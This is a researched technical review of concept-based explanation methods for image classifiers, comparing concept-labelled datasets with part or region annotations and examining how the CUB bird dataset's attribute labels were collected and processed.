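# Benchmark datasets for concept-based explainability and the risk of fitting a method to one dataset's annotations

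## What does a concept-based explanation need from a dataset?

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence that explains an image classifier's output in terms of properties with everyday names, such as "black throat" or "striped wing". Older methods mostly work on pixels and produce an attribution map, a heatmap that estimates how much the output depends on each area of the image. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, objected that such a map applies to only one image and that users can't control which concepts it picks up.

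*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) includes a photograph of an American Redstart, a small songbird, with a clearly visible black throat. A classifier outputs the species. A concept-based explanation also identifies the named properties that led to that output, which could reasonably include "black throat".

A concept is a property with a human-readable name that an image can show. Some concepts are parts of an object, such as a wing. Others are attributes, meaning properties of a part (the throat is black) or of the whole object (the bird is small). The distinction is partly a matter of convention. Maji points out in *A Taxonomy of Part and Attribute Discovery Techniques* that two parts, "red beak" and "yellow beak", separate two birds just as well as one part, "beak", with two possible colours. The choice matters when someone has to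 mark where a concept is, because people usually mark parts, so the location of "black throat" is the location of the throat.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the best-known design its current form. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts concepts from the image and then predicts the class from those concepts alone:

ŷ = f(ĉ), where ĉ = g(x)

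Here x is the photograph, ĉ is a list of concept scores and ŷ is the predicted species. For the redstart, g might output 0.97 for "black throat" and 0.02 for "white throat", and f predicts "American Redstart" from the whole list. A user can read and correct the scores. If g wrongly gives "white throat" a high score, the user can set it to zero and f recomputes the species.

Training requires triples of image, concept labels and class. Koh and colleagues compare three ways to use them:

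- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true concept labels.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to the scores that g produces.
- Joint training fits both at once, by minimising the class error plus λ times the concept error. A small λ favours getting the species right over getting the concepts right.

After training, the model needs only the image. Koh and colleagues evaluate it by task accuracy (the share of classes it predicts correctly) and concept accuracy (the share of concepts it predicts correctly).

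Because a concept score is a number, it can carry more information than whether the concept is present. In joint training, the class error also shapes the scores, so small variations in the "black throat" score could come to encode which black-throated species the bird belongs to. Leakage is class information that concept scores carry beyond what the named concepts express. A concept embedding model, a CBM variant that gives each concept a vector as well as a score, leaves more room for leakage because the class predictor also receives the vectors.

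### Concept activation vectors and post-hoc CBMs

Many classifiers already exist and nobody trained them on concepts. For these, Kim and colleagues look for a concept inside the network. An analyst collects a set P of pictures of black-throated birds and a set N of random pictures, runs both through the trained classifier, and records the activations h(x) at one layer. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to the boundary:

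v = the normal to the plane that separates {h(x) : x in P} from {h(x) : x in N}

To test whether the concept matters for a class, Kim and colleagues take the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations and multiply it by v. A positive result means that moving the activations slightly towards "black throat" raises the redstart score. They report the share of redstart photographs with a positive result. Even a random set of pictures yields a direction, so they repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its share differs consistently from one half.

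The example pictures can come from outside the classifier's training data. Kim and colleagues made some of their vectors from about 30 pictures found with a search engine.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, joined the two ideas. A post-hoc CBM leaves the trained classifier as it is, computes one vector v for each concept, and measures how far the activations of an image extend along each vector. A sparse linear classifier f, which gives most concepts a weight of zero, then predicts the class:

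ŷ = f(ĉ), where ĉⱼ = ⟨h(x), vⱼ⟩ / ‖vⱼ‖²

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 50 pairs of pictures per concept. In most of their experiments, the pictures came from a probe dataset, a concept-labelled dataset used to explain a model trained on other data. For example, to explain a classifier of the small everyday photographs in CIFAR-100, they took 170 concepts from BRODEN, a separate collection with labels for objects, settings and textures. They also showed that words can replace pictures. CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space, can produce a vector for "stripes" from the word alone.

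### What training needs and what testing needs

Concept-based methods differ in what they need for training. A standard CBM needs concept labels for its training images. A concept activation vector or a post-hoc CBM needs a few dozen examples per concept, which can come from any source, or possibly just the concept's name. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) groups methods by this requirement and describes a tradeoff in which human labels give more control over the concepts and more trust in them, while methods without labels scale with no human effort.

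A post-hoc CBM can be built from words alone, but checking its score for "black throat" still requires someone to record whether the throat in the photograph is black. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) uses different tests for models that discover their own concepts, because no list of correct answers exists for them. One of these tests measures whether the image regions tied to a concept resemble each other from picture to picture. This checks only consistency, so a model could pass by responding to wings every time under the name "throat".

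Where human annotation does exist, it can settle up to three questions about the redstart photograph.

**Is the concept in the image?** This question is about the photograph, not a model. A per-image label answers it directly because a person has looked at the picture and recorded whether it shows, for example, a black throat. A class-level label is weaker because it describes the whole species, and the dataset's makers copy it to every image of that species. Koh and colleagues give the example of crows: if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". Male redstarts have black throats and females have pale ones, so in a collection with mostly males, every female would be falsely labelled "black throat". Class-level labels can also be wrong when part of the bird is hidden. If a leaf covered a bird's dark legs, the label "dark legs" would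 be true of the bird but not of what the picture shows.

To test whether a model predicts a concept correctly, the tester compares the model's score with the label, so the result depends on the label's accuracy. With class-level labels, concept accuracy measures agreement with what is typical of the species. Post-hoc CBMs are harder to test because their scores are projections with no natural cut-off between yes and no. Aysel and colleagues rank concepts by multiplying each concept's score by its weight for the predicted class in the final classifier, then check whether the top-ranked concepts are in the image. In their redstart example, the top-ranked concept was "white throat".

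**Does the model find it in the right place?** Male redstarts have both a black throat and orange wing patches, so a model's high "black throat" score may depend on the patches even when the throat is black. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) states the requirement that a wing concept ought to correspond to the wing. Localisation is the match between the area that a method indicates for a concept and the area that people marked for it. Testing localisation requires a region annotation, which can be a mask (the exact pixels), a box or a keypoint (a single point).

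| Annotation | For the redstart photograph | Is the concept in the image? | Does the model predict it? | Does the model find it in the right place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level label | Redstarts have black throats | Only if this bird is typical | Tests agreement with the species norm | No |
| Per-image label | This photograph shows a black throat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keypoint on the part | One point on the throat | Shows that the throat is visible, not its colour | Not without a label | Coarsely: is the point inside the indicated area? |
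| Box around the part | A rectangle around the throat | As for the keypoint | Not without a label | Approximately, as the box includes some surroundings |
| Mask of the part | The pixels of the throat | As for the keypoint | Not without a label | Yes, in detail |

A localisation test of an attribute such as a part's colour usually needs both a per-image label for the colour and a region marking the part in the same image. Concepts such as "small bird" can't be tested this way because they have no region of their own, and Aysel and colleagues left out concepts of overall size, shape and colour when they tested location.

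The choice between masks and keypoints depends largely on the cost of annotation. Aysel and colleagues consider overlap with a mask the rigorous check, but they use keypoints because masks for each concept were not available. Scores such as the Energy Pointing Game in *CBM-Bench* differ in the type of annotation they require.

Regions can also help in training. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe that a label indicates whether a property is present but does not specify which visual evidence should support it. Their CBM computes a map of evidence for each concept, and training raises the map's values inside the annotated region and lowers them outside it. They consider a well-placed map insufficient, because the features a network computes at one location can encode information from elsewhere in the image. So they also blur and scramble the region, and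 train the model so that this lowers the concept score more than disturbing another region of the same image does. Running that comparison on the redstart requires an outline of the throat and preferably of other parts too.

Few datasets offer all this. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) notes that very few real-world datasets include even concept labels. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) called missing part locations an obstacle to research on attributes. The paper's own dataset, CUB-200-2011 (CUB), has both attributes and part locations, and it became the usual benchmark.

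### Three senses of overfitting to a benchmark

When most comparisons use one dataset, a high score on it can overstate performance on other datasets. People call this overfitting to the benchmark, but the phrase covers three different problems, one with a trained model, one with a method, and one with a whole field.

A trained model can fit quirks of the labels. If a dataset labels every redstart "black throat", a model that recognises the species by its wing patches and then outputs the species' typical concepts gets perfect concept accuracy, even on pale-throated females. Quirks can also come from annotators' mistakes. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) shows a photograph in which only the head is visible, yet the annotator recorded properties of the body and tail. A held-out test set doesn't reveal this problem as it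 would textbook overfitting, where a model memorises its training images and fails on new ones. The held-out labels come from the same process, so a model that has learned the quirks still scores well. Koh and colleagues similarly caution that a model relying on spurious correlations can have high concept accuracy if the validation data are skewed.

A researcher can also tune a method's design and settings to one dataset. Settings such as λ have to come from somewhere, and Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 for birds and λ = 1 for knee x-rays, using validation images kept apart from the test set. That is normal practice. The trouble begins when the test images themselves guide the choice. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measure the resulting inflation as

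gap = A(s_test) − A(s_val)

where A is accuracy on the test set, s_test is the group of settings that does best on the test set, and s_val is the group that does best on separate validation data. Both come from the same pool of candidates, so the gap can never be negative.

This kind of tuning extends beyond numerical settings. *AMLB* (2022), a benchmark for software that builds machine learning models automatically, describes a slower version in which developers test on the public datasets, improve their systems, and test again. After enough rounds, the datasets no longer count as unseen. For a concept-based method, the result might be a patch size that happens to suit beaks, or an architecture with one slot for each bird part.

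The remaining problem can arise even if every researcher follows good practice. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, explains that if each group uses a shared test set only once, the community as a whole still uses it many times, and the best model may just happen to suit that set. Suppose 20 methods all have a true accuracy of 80% and are tested on the same 5,000 images. Chance alone would give each measured accuracy a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 20 scores would be about one point above the true accuracy, and a paper could report that difference as progress. In practice, methods tend to fail on the same difficult images, which makes the effect smaller.

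Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that researchers use benchmarks for years and develop later models in light of earlier results. The models are then no longer statistically independent of the test set, so the standard guarantees about test accuracy no longer apply directly. Keeping the test images secret does not restore these guarantees, because the published scores already contain information about the images.

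Each problem needs a different check. Relabelling the same photographs, image by image and with regions marked, would expose a model that has learned patterns specific to the old labels. New bird photographs, labelled in the old way, would show how much of a method's lead came from tuning or luck on the original images. Only a second dataset with comparable annotation would show whether a method, or a decade of selection among methods, suits birds better than cars or skin lesions.

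## Which image datasets label concepts, and which also mark where they are?

To serve as a second benchmark alongside CUB, a dataset must label the same images with classes to predict, the properties each image shows, and the locations of those properties. Many datasets have one or two of these kinds of label. Only a handful have all three, and each of those has a drawback that makes it hard to use in place of CUB.

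Researchers built most of these datasets for purposes other than explainability. They collected attributes largely to help models recognise classes they had never seen, and drew part masks largely to train models that outline parts. Neither purpose required both kinds of annotation, and *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) describes part annotation as difficult and costly. It also observes that most part datasets cover a single domain, such as cars or people.

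The table gives each dataset's size as released, since later studies often use only a portion. The figures for three of the datasets come from the papers that introduced them: *PACO* (Ramanathan, Kalia and colleagues, 2023), *PartImageNet* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2021) and, for RIVAL10, *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022). The counts for Pascal-Part, ADE20K and Fashionpedia also come from *PACO*, and those for MonuMAI, FunnyBirds, Flower102 and Food101 come from Yan and colleagues. Sizes marked "about" are widely quoted figures, rounded.

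| Dataset | Domain | Images | Classes | Concepts | Label level | Region type | What the regions mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes 2 | Animals | about 37,000 | 50 | 85 attributes | Per class | None | – |
| Flower102 | Flowers | 8,189 | 102 | 1,068 | Per class, machine-made | None | – |
| Food101 | Dishes | 101,000 | 101 | 1,087 | Per class, machine-made | None | – |
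| SUN Attributes | Scenes | about 14,000 | about 700 | 102 attributes | Per image | None | – |
| aPascal/aYahoo | Everyday objects | about 15,000 objects | 32 | 64 attributes | Per object | Box | Whole object |
| Derm7pt | Skin lesions | about 1,000 cases | 5 | 7 criteria | Per case | None | – |
| SkinCon | Skin disease | about 3,200 | Those of its source | 48 clinical terms | Per image | None | – |
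| Osteoarthritis Initiative | Knee X-rays | about 36,000 in CBM work | 4 grades | 10 graded signs | Per image | None | – |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | about 224,000 | None separate | 14 findings | Per image, machine-made | None | – |
| PartImageNet | Animals, vehicles, bottles | 24,095 | 158 | 40 parts | Per image | Mask | Parts |
| Pascal-Part | Animals, people, objects | 10,000 or 19,000 (counts differ) | 20 | 193 parts | Per object | Mask | Parts |
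| ADE20K | Scenes | 27,600, of which 12,600 have part masks | 2,693 object types | 476 parts, 1,314 attributes | Per object, no negatives for attributes | Mask | Objects and parts |
| Broden | Mixed | about 63,000 | None | about 1,200 | Per pixel or per image | Mask for most types | Objects, parts, materials, colours |
| MonuMAI | Building facades | 1,514 | 4 | 15 elements | Per image | Box | Parts of a named shape |
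| PACO | Household objects | 76,700 with part masks | 75 | 456 parts, 55 attributes | Per object and part | Mask | Parts, many with attribute labels |
| Fashionpedia | Clothing | 48,800 | 27 garment types | 19 parts, 294 attributes | Per garment and part | Mask | Garments and parts |
| CelebA with CelebAMask-HQ | Faces | about 203,000, of which about 30,000 have masks | None suited to CBMs | 40 attributes | Per image | Mask | Parts of the face |
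| RIVAL10 | Animals, vehicles | 26,484 | 10 | 18 attributes | Per image | Mask | Attributes, 7 of them by the whole object |
| ISIC 2018 attribute task | Skin lesions | about 2,600 | Separate task | 5 patterns | Per image | Mask | Attributes |
| LIDC-IDRI | Chest CT scans | about 1,000 scans | Malignancy rating | 8 other ratings | Per nodule | Outline | Whole nodule |
| CUB | Birds | 11,788 | 200 | 312 attributes | Per image | Keypoint | Parts |
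| FunnyBirds | Computer-drawn birds | 50,500 | 50 | 26 part variants | Per image, from the renderer | Mask | Part variants |
| SUB | Generated birds | about 38,000 | 33 | 45 attributes | Per image, set by the generator | None | – |

### Labels without regions

Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) has photographs of 50 kinds of animal and one list of 85 attributes for each kind. This requires 50 × 85 = 4,250 labels, whereas labelling every photograph separately would require about three million. As with all class-level labels, a photograph may not show an attribute it is labelled with, so a close-up of a zebra's head is still labelled as showing a tail. Some attributes, such as "nocturnal" and "timid", describe habits that a photograph could rarely confirm. None of this mattered for the dataset's original use, in which a model uses a description of a typical animal to identify a kind that was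 not in its training data.

Papers don't always make clear whether concept labels describe a whole class or a single image. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains CBMs on AwA2, CUB and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and describes all three as having human-annotated concepts. That is correct, but people judged whole species for AwA2 and individual photographs for CUB and CelebA, so a concept accuracy of 95% would mean something different on AwA2.

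Flower102 and Food101 have no concept labels. Yan and colleagues use lists released with an earlier method that needs no human concept labels, and every image inherits the list for its class. A flower class has 13.6 concepts on average and a dish class has 12.4. The lists barely overlap. The 102 flower lists have about 1,390 entries but 1,068 different concepts, so the average concept belongs to only 1.3 flowers, and for Food101 the average is about 1.15 dishes. Predicting a concept on these datasets is therefore almost the same task as predicting the class, and Yan and colleagues note that the concept scores measure agreement with the lists.

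Six datasets in the table label individual images, objects or cases but don't mark their parts. SUN Attributes describes scenes, and many of its attributes, such as "natural light" or "open area", apply to the whole picture, so there would be little to outline. aPascal/aYahoo labels everyday objects with attributes such as "furry" or "has wheel". It has a box around each object, which is enough to test whether a model relies on the area containing a car but not whether it relies on the wheel.

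The other four are medical:

- SkinCon has dermatologists' labels for 48 clinical terms, such as "ulcer" and "plaque", on photographs from existing skin disease collections.
- Derm7pt records the seven criteria of a checklist for diagnosing melanoma. Each case has an ordinary photograph and a magnified one, and the labels belong to the case, so a sign visible only under magnification also counts for the ordinary photograph.
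- The Osteoarthritis Initiative is a long-running study of knee disease. Koh and colleagues used ten of its graded signs as concepts and the severity of the arthritis as the class. Several of these signs name a place, such as bone spurs on the inner side of the thigh bone, but the labels don't mark that place on the X-ray.
- CheXpert has labels for 14 findings, which software extracted from radiologists' written reports. An error can come from the report or from the software. The findings are also usually what a model has to predict, which leaves no separate class for them to explain.

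All six datasets can be used to test whether a model predicts a concept. The medical ones may be better for this than most photograph collections, because specialists supplied the judgements (indirectly, in CheXpert's case) and doctors already use the concepts to reach a diagnosis. To test localisation on any of the six, someone would have to mark where the concepts appear in the images.

### Part masks without attributes

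PartImageNet is the most convenient of the part datasets for testing a classifier. He and colleagues took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted by object class, and discarded any that showed more than one suitable object. Annotators then outlined the visible parts, 111,960 in total. A randomly chosen subset went to inspectors, and examiners reviewed most of the images at the end. (The paper gives 158 classes, although its own breakdown by type of object adds up to 162.)

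The number of concepts depends on whether parts with the same name are counted together. He and colleagues sorted the classes into 11 groups and gave every class in a group the same parts. Counting each group's parts separately, so that "quadruped head" and "bird head" are two concepts, gives 40. Counting each part name once gives 13, and counting each class's parts separately gives 609, the figure in Ramanathan and colleagues' comparison.

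PartImageNet gives all classes in a group the same parts, which makes annotation consistent but removes most of what separates the classes. All 46 quadruped classes share four parts (head, body, foot and tail). Four yes-or-no labels allow only 16 combinations, so even perfect labels could not distinguish all 46 classes. Horns would help distinguish some of them, but annotators counted horns as part of the head. Alshami and colleagues trained a classifier on the true part labels, and it reached only about 12% accuracy. A CBM with much higher accuracy must be using information about the class other than which parts are present. The dataset is therefore useful for studying leakage, but it is a poor example of a task that people could solve from the concepts.

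Pascal-Part adds part masks to an older collection of photographs with 20 classes, including people, animals, vehicles and furniture. Its parts are much finer than PartImageNet's, with separate labels for left and right eyes and for upper and lower legs, for example. Ramanathan et al. count 19,000 images while He et al. count 10,000, possibly because one count leaves out the test images. Many of the photographs show several objects, which is a problem for a classifier that outputs a single class.

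ADE20K contains images of scenes such as kitchens and streets, with outlines for objects and some of their parts. Counts also vary for this dataset, and *PartImageNet++ Dataset* reports part labels for 80 kinds of object. Ramanathan and colleagues list 476 object-specific parts, but add that ADE20K's benchmark for outlining parts covers only 8 kinds of object because the others have too few annotations.

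Part datasets generally lack attributes, but ADE20K is a partial exception. Ramanathan and colleagues count about 31,400 part masks in it with at least one attribute. However, ADE20K has no negative labels for attributes. If a chair leg isn't labeled "wooden", it may not be wooden, or the annotator may not have mentioned it. A tester can therefore check whether a model finds the recorded attributes, but can't count its false positives.

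Broden, which post-hoc CBMs use as a probe dataset, merges ADE20K, Pascal-Part and several other datasets. It covers objects, parts, materials, colours, textures and settings. Texture and setting labels apply to the whole image, while software assigned the colour labels pixel by pixel. Broden has no classification task of its own, so it works as a probe dataset but can't be used alone to train and compare CBMs.

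Part masks can also serve as labels for presence, because if annotators outline every visible part, any part without a mask is not visible. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) uses part annotations this way to study CLIP, which matches images with text. For a class that usually has a certain part, it compares photographs in which the part is visible with photographs in which it is not. On CUB, CLIP's average score for the part was 15.58 when it was visible and 15.61 when it was not. Class-level labels could not have revealed this, because they would be the same for both groups.

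### Datasets with both attributes and regions

These examples suggest that datasets with marked regions mostly label parts, while datasets with attributes mostly don't show where the attributes are. Ramanathan and colleagues described much the same gap in 2023. They found no large benchmark for common objects that combined part masks with object and part attributes, only specialised ones for clothing, birds and pedestrians. Large attribute collections did exist, such as Visual Attributes in the Wild, which has 620 attributes and outlines of the objects, but it has no attributes for parts and averages only 3.6 attribute labels per image.

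Ramanathan and colleagues built **PACO** from LVIS, a collection of everyday photographs, and Ego4D, a collection of first-person video. To choose the parts, they searched the web for diagrams with queries such as "parts of a car" and kept parts that are easy to distinguish and visible in most examples. This gave 200 part names, or 456 if parts of different objects, such as a chair's leg and a dog's leg, count separately. Annotators outlined 641,000 parts on 260,000 objects, with one mask covering all of a car's wheels, for example.

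Annotators also labelled attributes for 297,000 of those parts. They judged all 55 attributes for each object and its parts in one sitting, so PACO records which attributes are absent as well as which are present. The labels agree with those of expert annotators more than 85% of the time.

PACO can therefore record that a mug's handle is red and show exactly where the handle is, which makes it a clear counterexample to the gap if only attributes and regions are considered. However, Ramanathan and colleagues chose its 29 colours, 10 patterns and markings, 13 materials and 3 levels of reflectance to separate objects of the same kind, such as one mug from another, so these attributes do little to distinguish a mug from a chair. A CBM trained to name the object would have to rely mainly on the parts, and Yan and colleagues used only PACO's parts as concepts.

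PACO would suit a test that does not involve predicting a class. One could take a blue mug with a red handle and check whether a model's score for "red handle" depends on the handle. The test would work for a concept activation vector or for a CBM's concept predictor on its own.

**RIVAL10.** The images in RIVAL10 also come from ImageNet, in ten classes such as truck, deer and frog. Moayeri and colleagues collected labels for 18 attributes and a mask for every attribute an image shows, and they describe it as the first dataset of general objects to offer both. A linear classifier given only the true attribute labels predicted the class with 93.3% accuracy, compared with about 12% for the part labels in PartImageNet.

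RIVAL10 uses "attribute" more broadly than this report does. Eight of its 18 attributes name something that can be present, such as "wheels", "wings" or "text". Seven describe the whole object ("metallic", "hairy", "wet", "tall", "long", "rectangular" and "patterned"), and their masks outline the whole object. The other three describe a property of a part ("colored-eyes", "floppy-ears" and "long-snout"). Only those three could be used to test whether models locate part attributes, as opposed to parts.

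The classes are also easy to tell apart, and many attributes follow from the class. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) treats an attribute as relevant to a class if it exceeds a 70% threshold in the annotations. For trucks, this selects "wheels", "tall", "long", "rectangular", "metallic" and "text". A model that recognises a truck could predict these six attributes without detecting any of them. RIVAL10's per-image labels would reveal this only for exceptions, such as a truck with no writing on it.

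The labels contain some errors. Moayeri and colleagues hired workers online, tested them before they started, and included images with known answers to check their work. On those images, workers averaged a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.84, so roughly one in five of the attributes they marked was wrong, and they missed about one in six of those present. Workers could remove false labels in a second round, when they drew the masks, but this round covered only attributes already marked as present, so it could not recover the missed ones. Their masks overlapped the reference masks by 0.745 on average, where 1 is a perfect match.

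CelebA labels each face for 40 attributes, such as "wearing lipstick", and CelebAMask-HQ adds masks of the lips, hair, eyes and other parts for some of the images. Neither dataset marks where the attributes are, so Yan and colleagues assigned each attribute to the relevant part, for example lipstick to the lips and hair colour to the hair. They left "bald", "blurry" and "young" without a region.

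CelebA also lacks natural classes for a CBM to predict, so Yan and colleagues follow earlier work and construct them from eight attributes, including "smiling" and "arched eyebrows". Each combination of attributes is a class, and they keep the 96 of 256 possible combinations that have at least 20 training images. Six of the eight attributes are also among the concepts, so the classes largely repeat what the model already has to predict. This makes the dataset a fair test of localisation, but not of whether concepts can explain a separate decision.

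MonuMAI has a more natural task. It contains photographs of building facades in four architectural styles, with expert-drawn boxes around 15 kinds of element. Some element names include a shape, such as "rounded arch", and the box encloses the whole arch, which merges part and attribute in the way Maji described for "red beak". The dataset's main limitation is its size. Yan and colleagues have 321 test images, so each image changes accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. They also had to group photographs by file name and time of capture before splitting them, presumably to avoid having near-identical shots of one building in both the training and test sets.

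Fashionpedia has masks for garments and their parts, together with 294 attributes. Moayeri and colleagues consider it the dataset most similar to RIVAL10. Fashionpedia's categories are types of garment, and since people usually wear several at once, a photograph typically has no single class to predict.

Two medical datasets come closer than most photograph collections to marking attributes directly. The organisers of the ISIC 2018 challenge, a public competition on skin lesions, released masks of five patterns that dermatologists look for under magnification, such as streaks and pigment networks. Each mask covers the pattern itself rather than the lesion or a part of it. A model that relied on the centre of a lesion to detect "streaks" would therefore fail a check against the masks if the streaks were at the edge. However, the masks cover very few concepts, and they did not come with a class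 to explain, because diagnosis was a separate task with its own images.

LIDC-IDRI is a collection of lung scans. Up to four radiologists outlined each larger nodule and rated its likelihood of being malignant, along with features such as calcification, roundness and spiculation (a spiky edge). The dataset therefore has attributes, regions and a label to predict. It also shows how far specialists disagree, which few of the other datasets do. Like RIVAL10's masks for "metallic", though, the outlines cover the whole object. Spiculation is visible at the edge of a nodule, but a model that relied only on the middle would still be using the outlined region. The malignancy rating is a radiologist's opinion, and most nodules have no biopsy result to check it against.

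Some datasets include both attributes and regions, and one of them, PACO, is far larger than CUB. But no dataset has many classes that differ in the attributes of their parts, where people have labelled those attributes in each image and marked their location. CUB comes closest, with 200 species and 312 attributes, most of which describe a part whose position is known, though it marks those parts only with points. This combination of classes, attributes and part positions probably explains much of CUB's dominance, along with the convenience of comparing new results with old ones.

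### What studies use after filtering

Few of these datasets work as concept benchmarks without changes. Researchers select images, merge concepts and drop classes, so two studies that name the same dataset may have tested quite different things.

Two 2026 studies that used Pascal-Part handled photographs containing several objects differently. Alshami and colleagues kept only photographs with one annotated object, because evidence for a concept is hard to interpret when another object's parts are also in view. Yan and colleagues cropped each object into a separate square image, with sides 1.2 times the longer side of the object's bounding box.

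| | Alshami and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 4,737 whole photographs | 11,626 crops |
| Test images | 2,379 | 5,894 |
| Classes | 20 | 12 |
| Part concepts | 89 | 34 |
| Left and right parts | Separate | Merged |
| Minimum examples per part | None stated | 20 training objects |

Most of the difference in concepts comes from merging. Alshami and colleagues treat the left and right eye as separate concepts, and do the same for ears, wings, legs and hands, so a model must tell left from right as well as find the part. Some of their concepts are also very rare. The rear view of a train carriage appears in only four training images, so a score for it is little evidence of how well a method works. None of the 89 names is a part of a chair, sofa, dining table or boat, although all four are among the 20 classes. The labels therefore can't distinguish a photograph of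 a sofa from one of a dining table, because neither has a positive concept.

Cropping also makes parts easier to localise, because they fill more of the image. If an object's longer side is half the width of a square photograph, the crop is 0.6 times as wide as the photograph and has 0.36 times its area. A part that covered 1% of the photograph then covers about 2.8% of the crop. A higher localisation score on the crops would therefore not necessarily mean that a method was better.

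PACO needed heavier filtering. Yan and colleagues used only the photographs from LVIS, which include about 209,000 objects with part masks. They kept an object only if it had at least three marked parts, the shorter side of its box was at least 64 pixels, and its masks were above a minimum size. They then dropped parts and classes with too few examples. This left 17,689 crops, or about 8% of the objects, covering 37 of the 75 classes and 133 of the 200 part names. The rules favour large, clearly visible objects, but they don't directly favour one method, because they depend only on the annotations and Yan and colleagues fixed them before training and applied them to every method.

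A missing label in PACO does not always mean that the object is absent, because checking every photograph for every kind of object would have cost too much. Yan and colleagues count a part as absent only where the annotation confirms it, and leave unconfirmed cases out of the concept scores. Treating every missing label as a "no" would penalise a model for correctly finding unlabelled parts.

Some researchers have made their own annotations instead. Balayn (2023), in *Datasets for the evaluation of explainability methods for computer vision models*, released images for which people had described a model's attribution maps in terms of concepts. The images come from small tasks, such as telling ambulances from vans, and were deliberately selected to be biased. These annotations describe what one model's maps highlight, so a different model would need new ones, whereas a mask of a wheel works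 for any model.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, sampled images from four datasets, covering birds, ImageNet animals, cars and skin disease, and marked points and boxes themselves to test localisation. For concepts such as "striped blue wing", they marked only the part, in this case the wing. They used GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, to decide whether the concept was in the image. A model that responded to any wing, whatever its colour or pattern, could score well on this test.

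## What do the CUB annotations record, and how reliable are they?

CUB began as a test of fine-grained recognition, the task of telling apart classes that look very similar, such as species of sparrow. *Caltech-UCSD Birds 200* introduced the first version in 2010. It used photographs from Flickr, each with a box around the bird, a rough outline of it and a set of attribute labels. In July 2011, Wah and colleagues released the current version, CUB-200-2011, which added part locations and roughly doubled the number of photographs per species. It has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 60 photographs for most species. Wah and colleagues limited the dataset to birds to keep the research manageable, and they expected many of the lessons to carry over to other animals, plants and objects.

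Besides the species and the box, each photograph has two kinds of detailed annotation, both from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks:

- **Attributes.** A worker answered 28 questions about the bird, such as the colour of its belly, for which there are 15 options. The options add up to 312, and the dataset stores each as a yes or no. Wah and colleagues took this vocabulary from an online tool for identifying birds. The worker also recorded a certainty for the answers: "not visible", "guessing", "probably" or "definitely".
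- **Parts.** Workers clicked on the centre of each of 15 parts, including the beak, the throat, the tail and each wing, or recorded that the part was not visible. Five workers did this for every photograph, and the official location is the median of their clicks.

The part locations are easier to check than the attributes. Wah and colleagues released all five workers' clicks and used the spread among them as the unit for measuring a part detector's error, so that an average worker is off by one unit. The attribute labels can't be checked this way because only one worker labelled each photograph. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) add in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* that the dataset does not record who gave which labels, so nobody can identify careless workers and exclude their labels.

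The certainty scores help only a little. Workers gave one score per question, however many options it had. A worker who can't decide whether a bill is dagger-shaped or hooked may be quite sure it isn't a cone, but a single "probably" can't record that difference. Collins and colleagues found that the performance of concept-based models changed, sometimes dramatically, depending on the probability they assigned to "probably".

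CUB probably became the standard test because it offers both kinds of annotation for 200 similar classes. However, Caltech warns that some of CUB's photographs also appear in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have trained on part of CUB's test set. Koh and colleagues' bird models start from such a network.

### From 312 attributes to 112 concepts

Most papers on CBMs use a processed version of the workers' labels that Koh and colleagues made in 2020. They considered the original labels too noisy because the workers were not bird experts and many options are hard to tell apart. For example, some workers marked a red belly and others a rufous (reddish-brown) one for the same species.

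Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the worker marked attribute j in photograph i, and 0 otherwise. The processing has three steps.

1. **Vote within each species.** For species k, compute pₖⱼ, the share of its photographs with aᵢⱼ = 1. The class-level label cₖⱼ is 1 if pₖⱼ is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
2. **Drop rare attributes.** Keep attribute j only if cₖⱼ is 1 for at least 10 of the 200 species. This leaves 112 attributes, which become the concepts.
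3. **Copy.** Give every photograph of species k the same list of 112 labels.

The result contains only 200 × 112 = 22,400 separate labels. These cover 11,788 × 112, or about 1.3 million, pairs of a photograph and a concept, because each of the 200 lists of 112 labels is repeated for about 60 photographs. The test photographs get their labels the same way as the training photographs.

This version is still in general use. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) follows the same procedure, with 4,796 photographs for training, 1,198 for validation and 5,794 for testing. The paper also uses a harder variant, CUB-Incomplete, which keeps 22 of the 112 concepts. The processed version is also easy to obtain, because PyTorch Concepts, a library for building concept-based models, downloads Koh and colleagues' files when a user asks for CUB.

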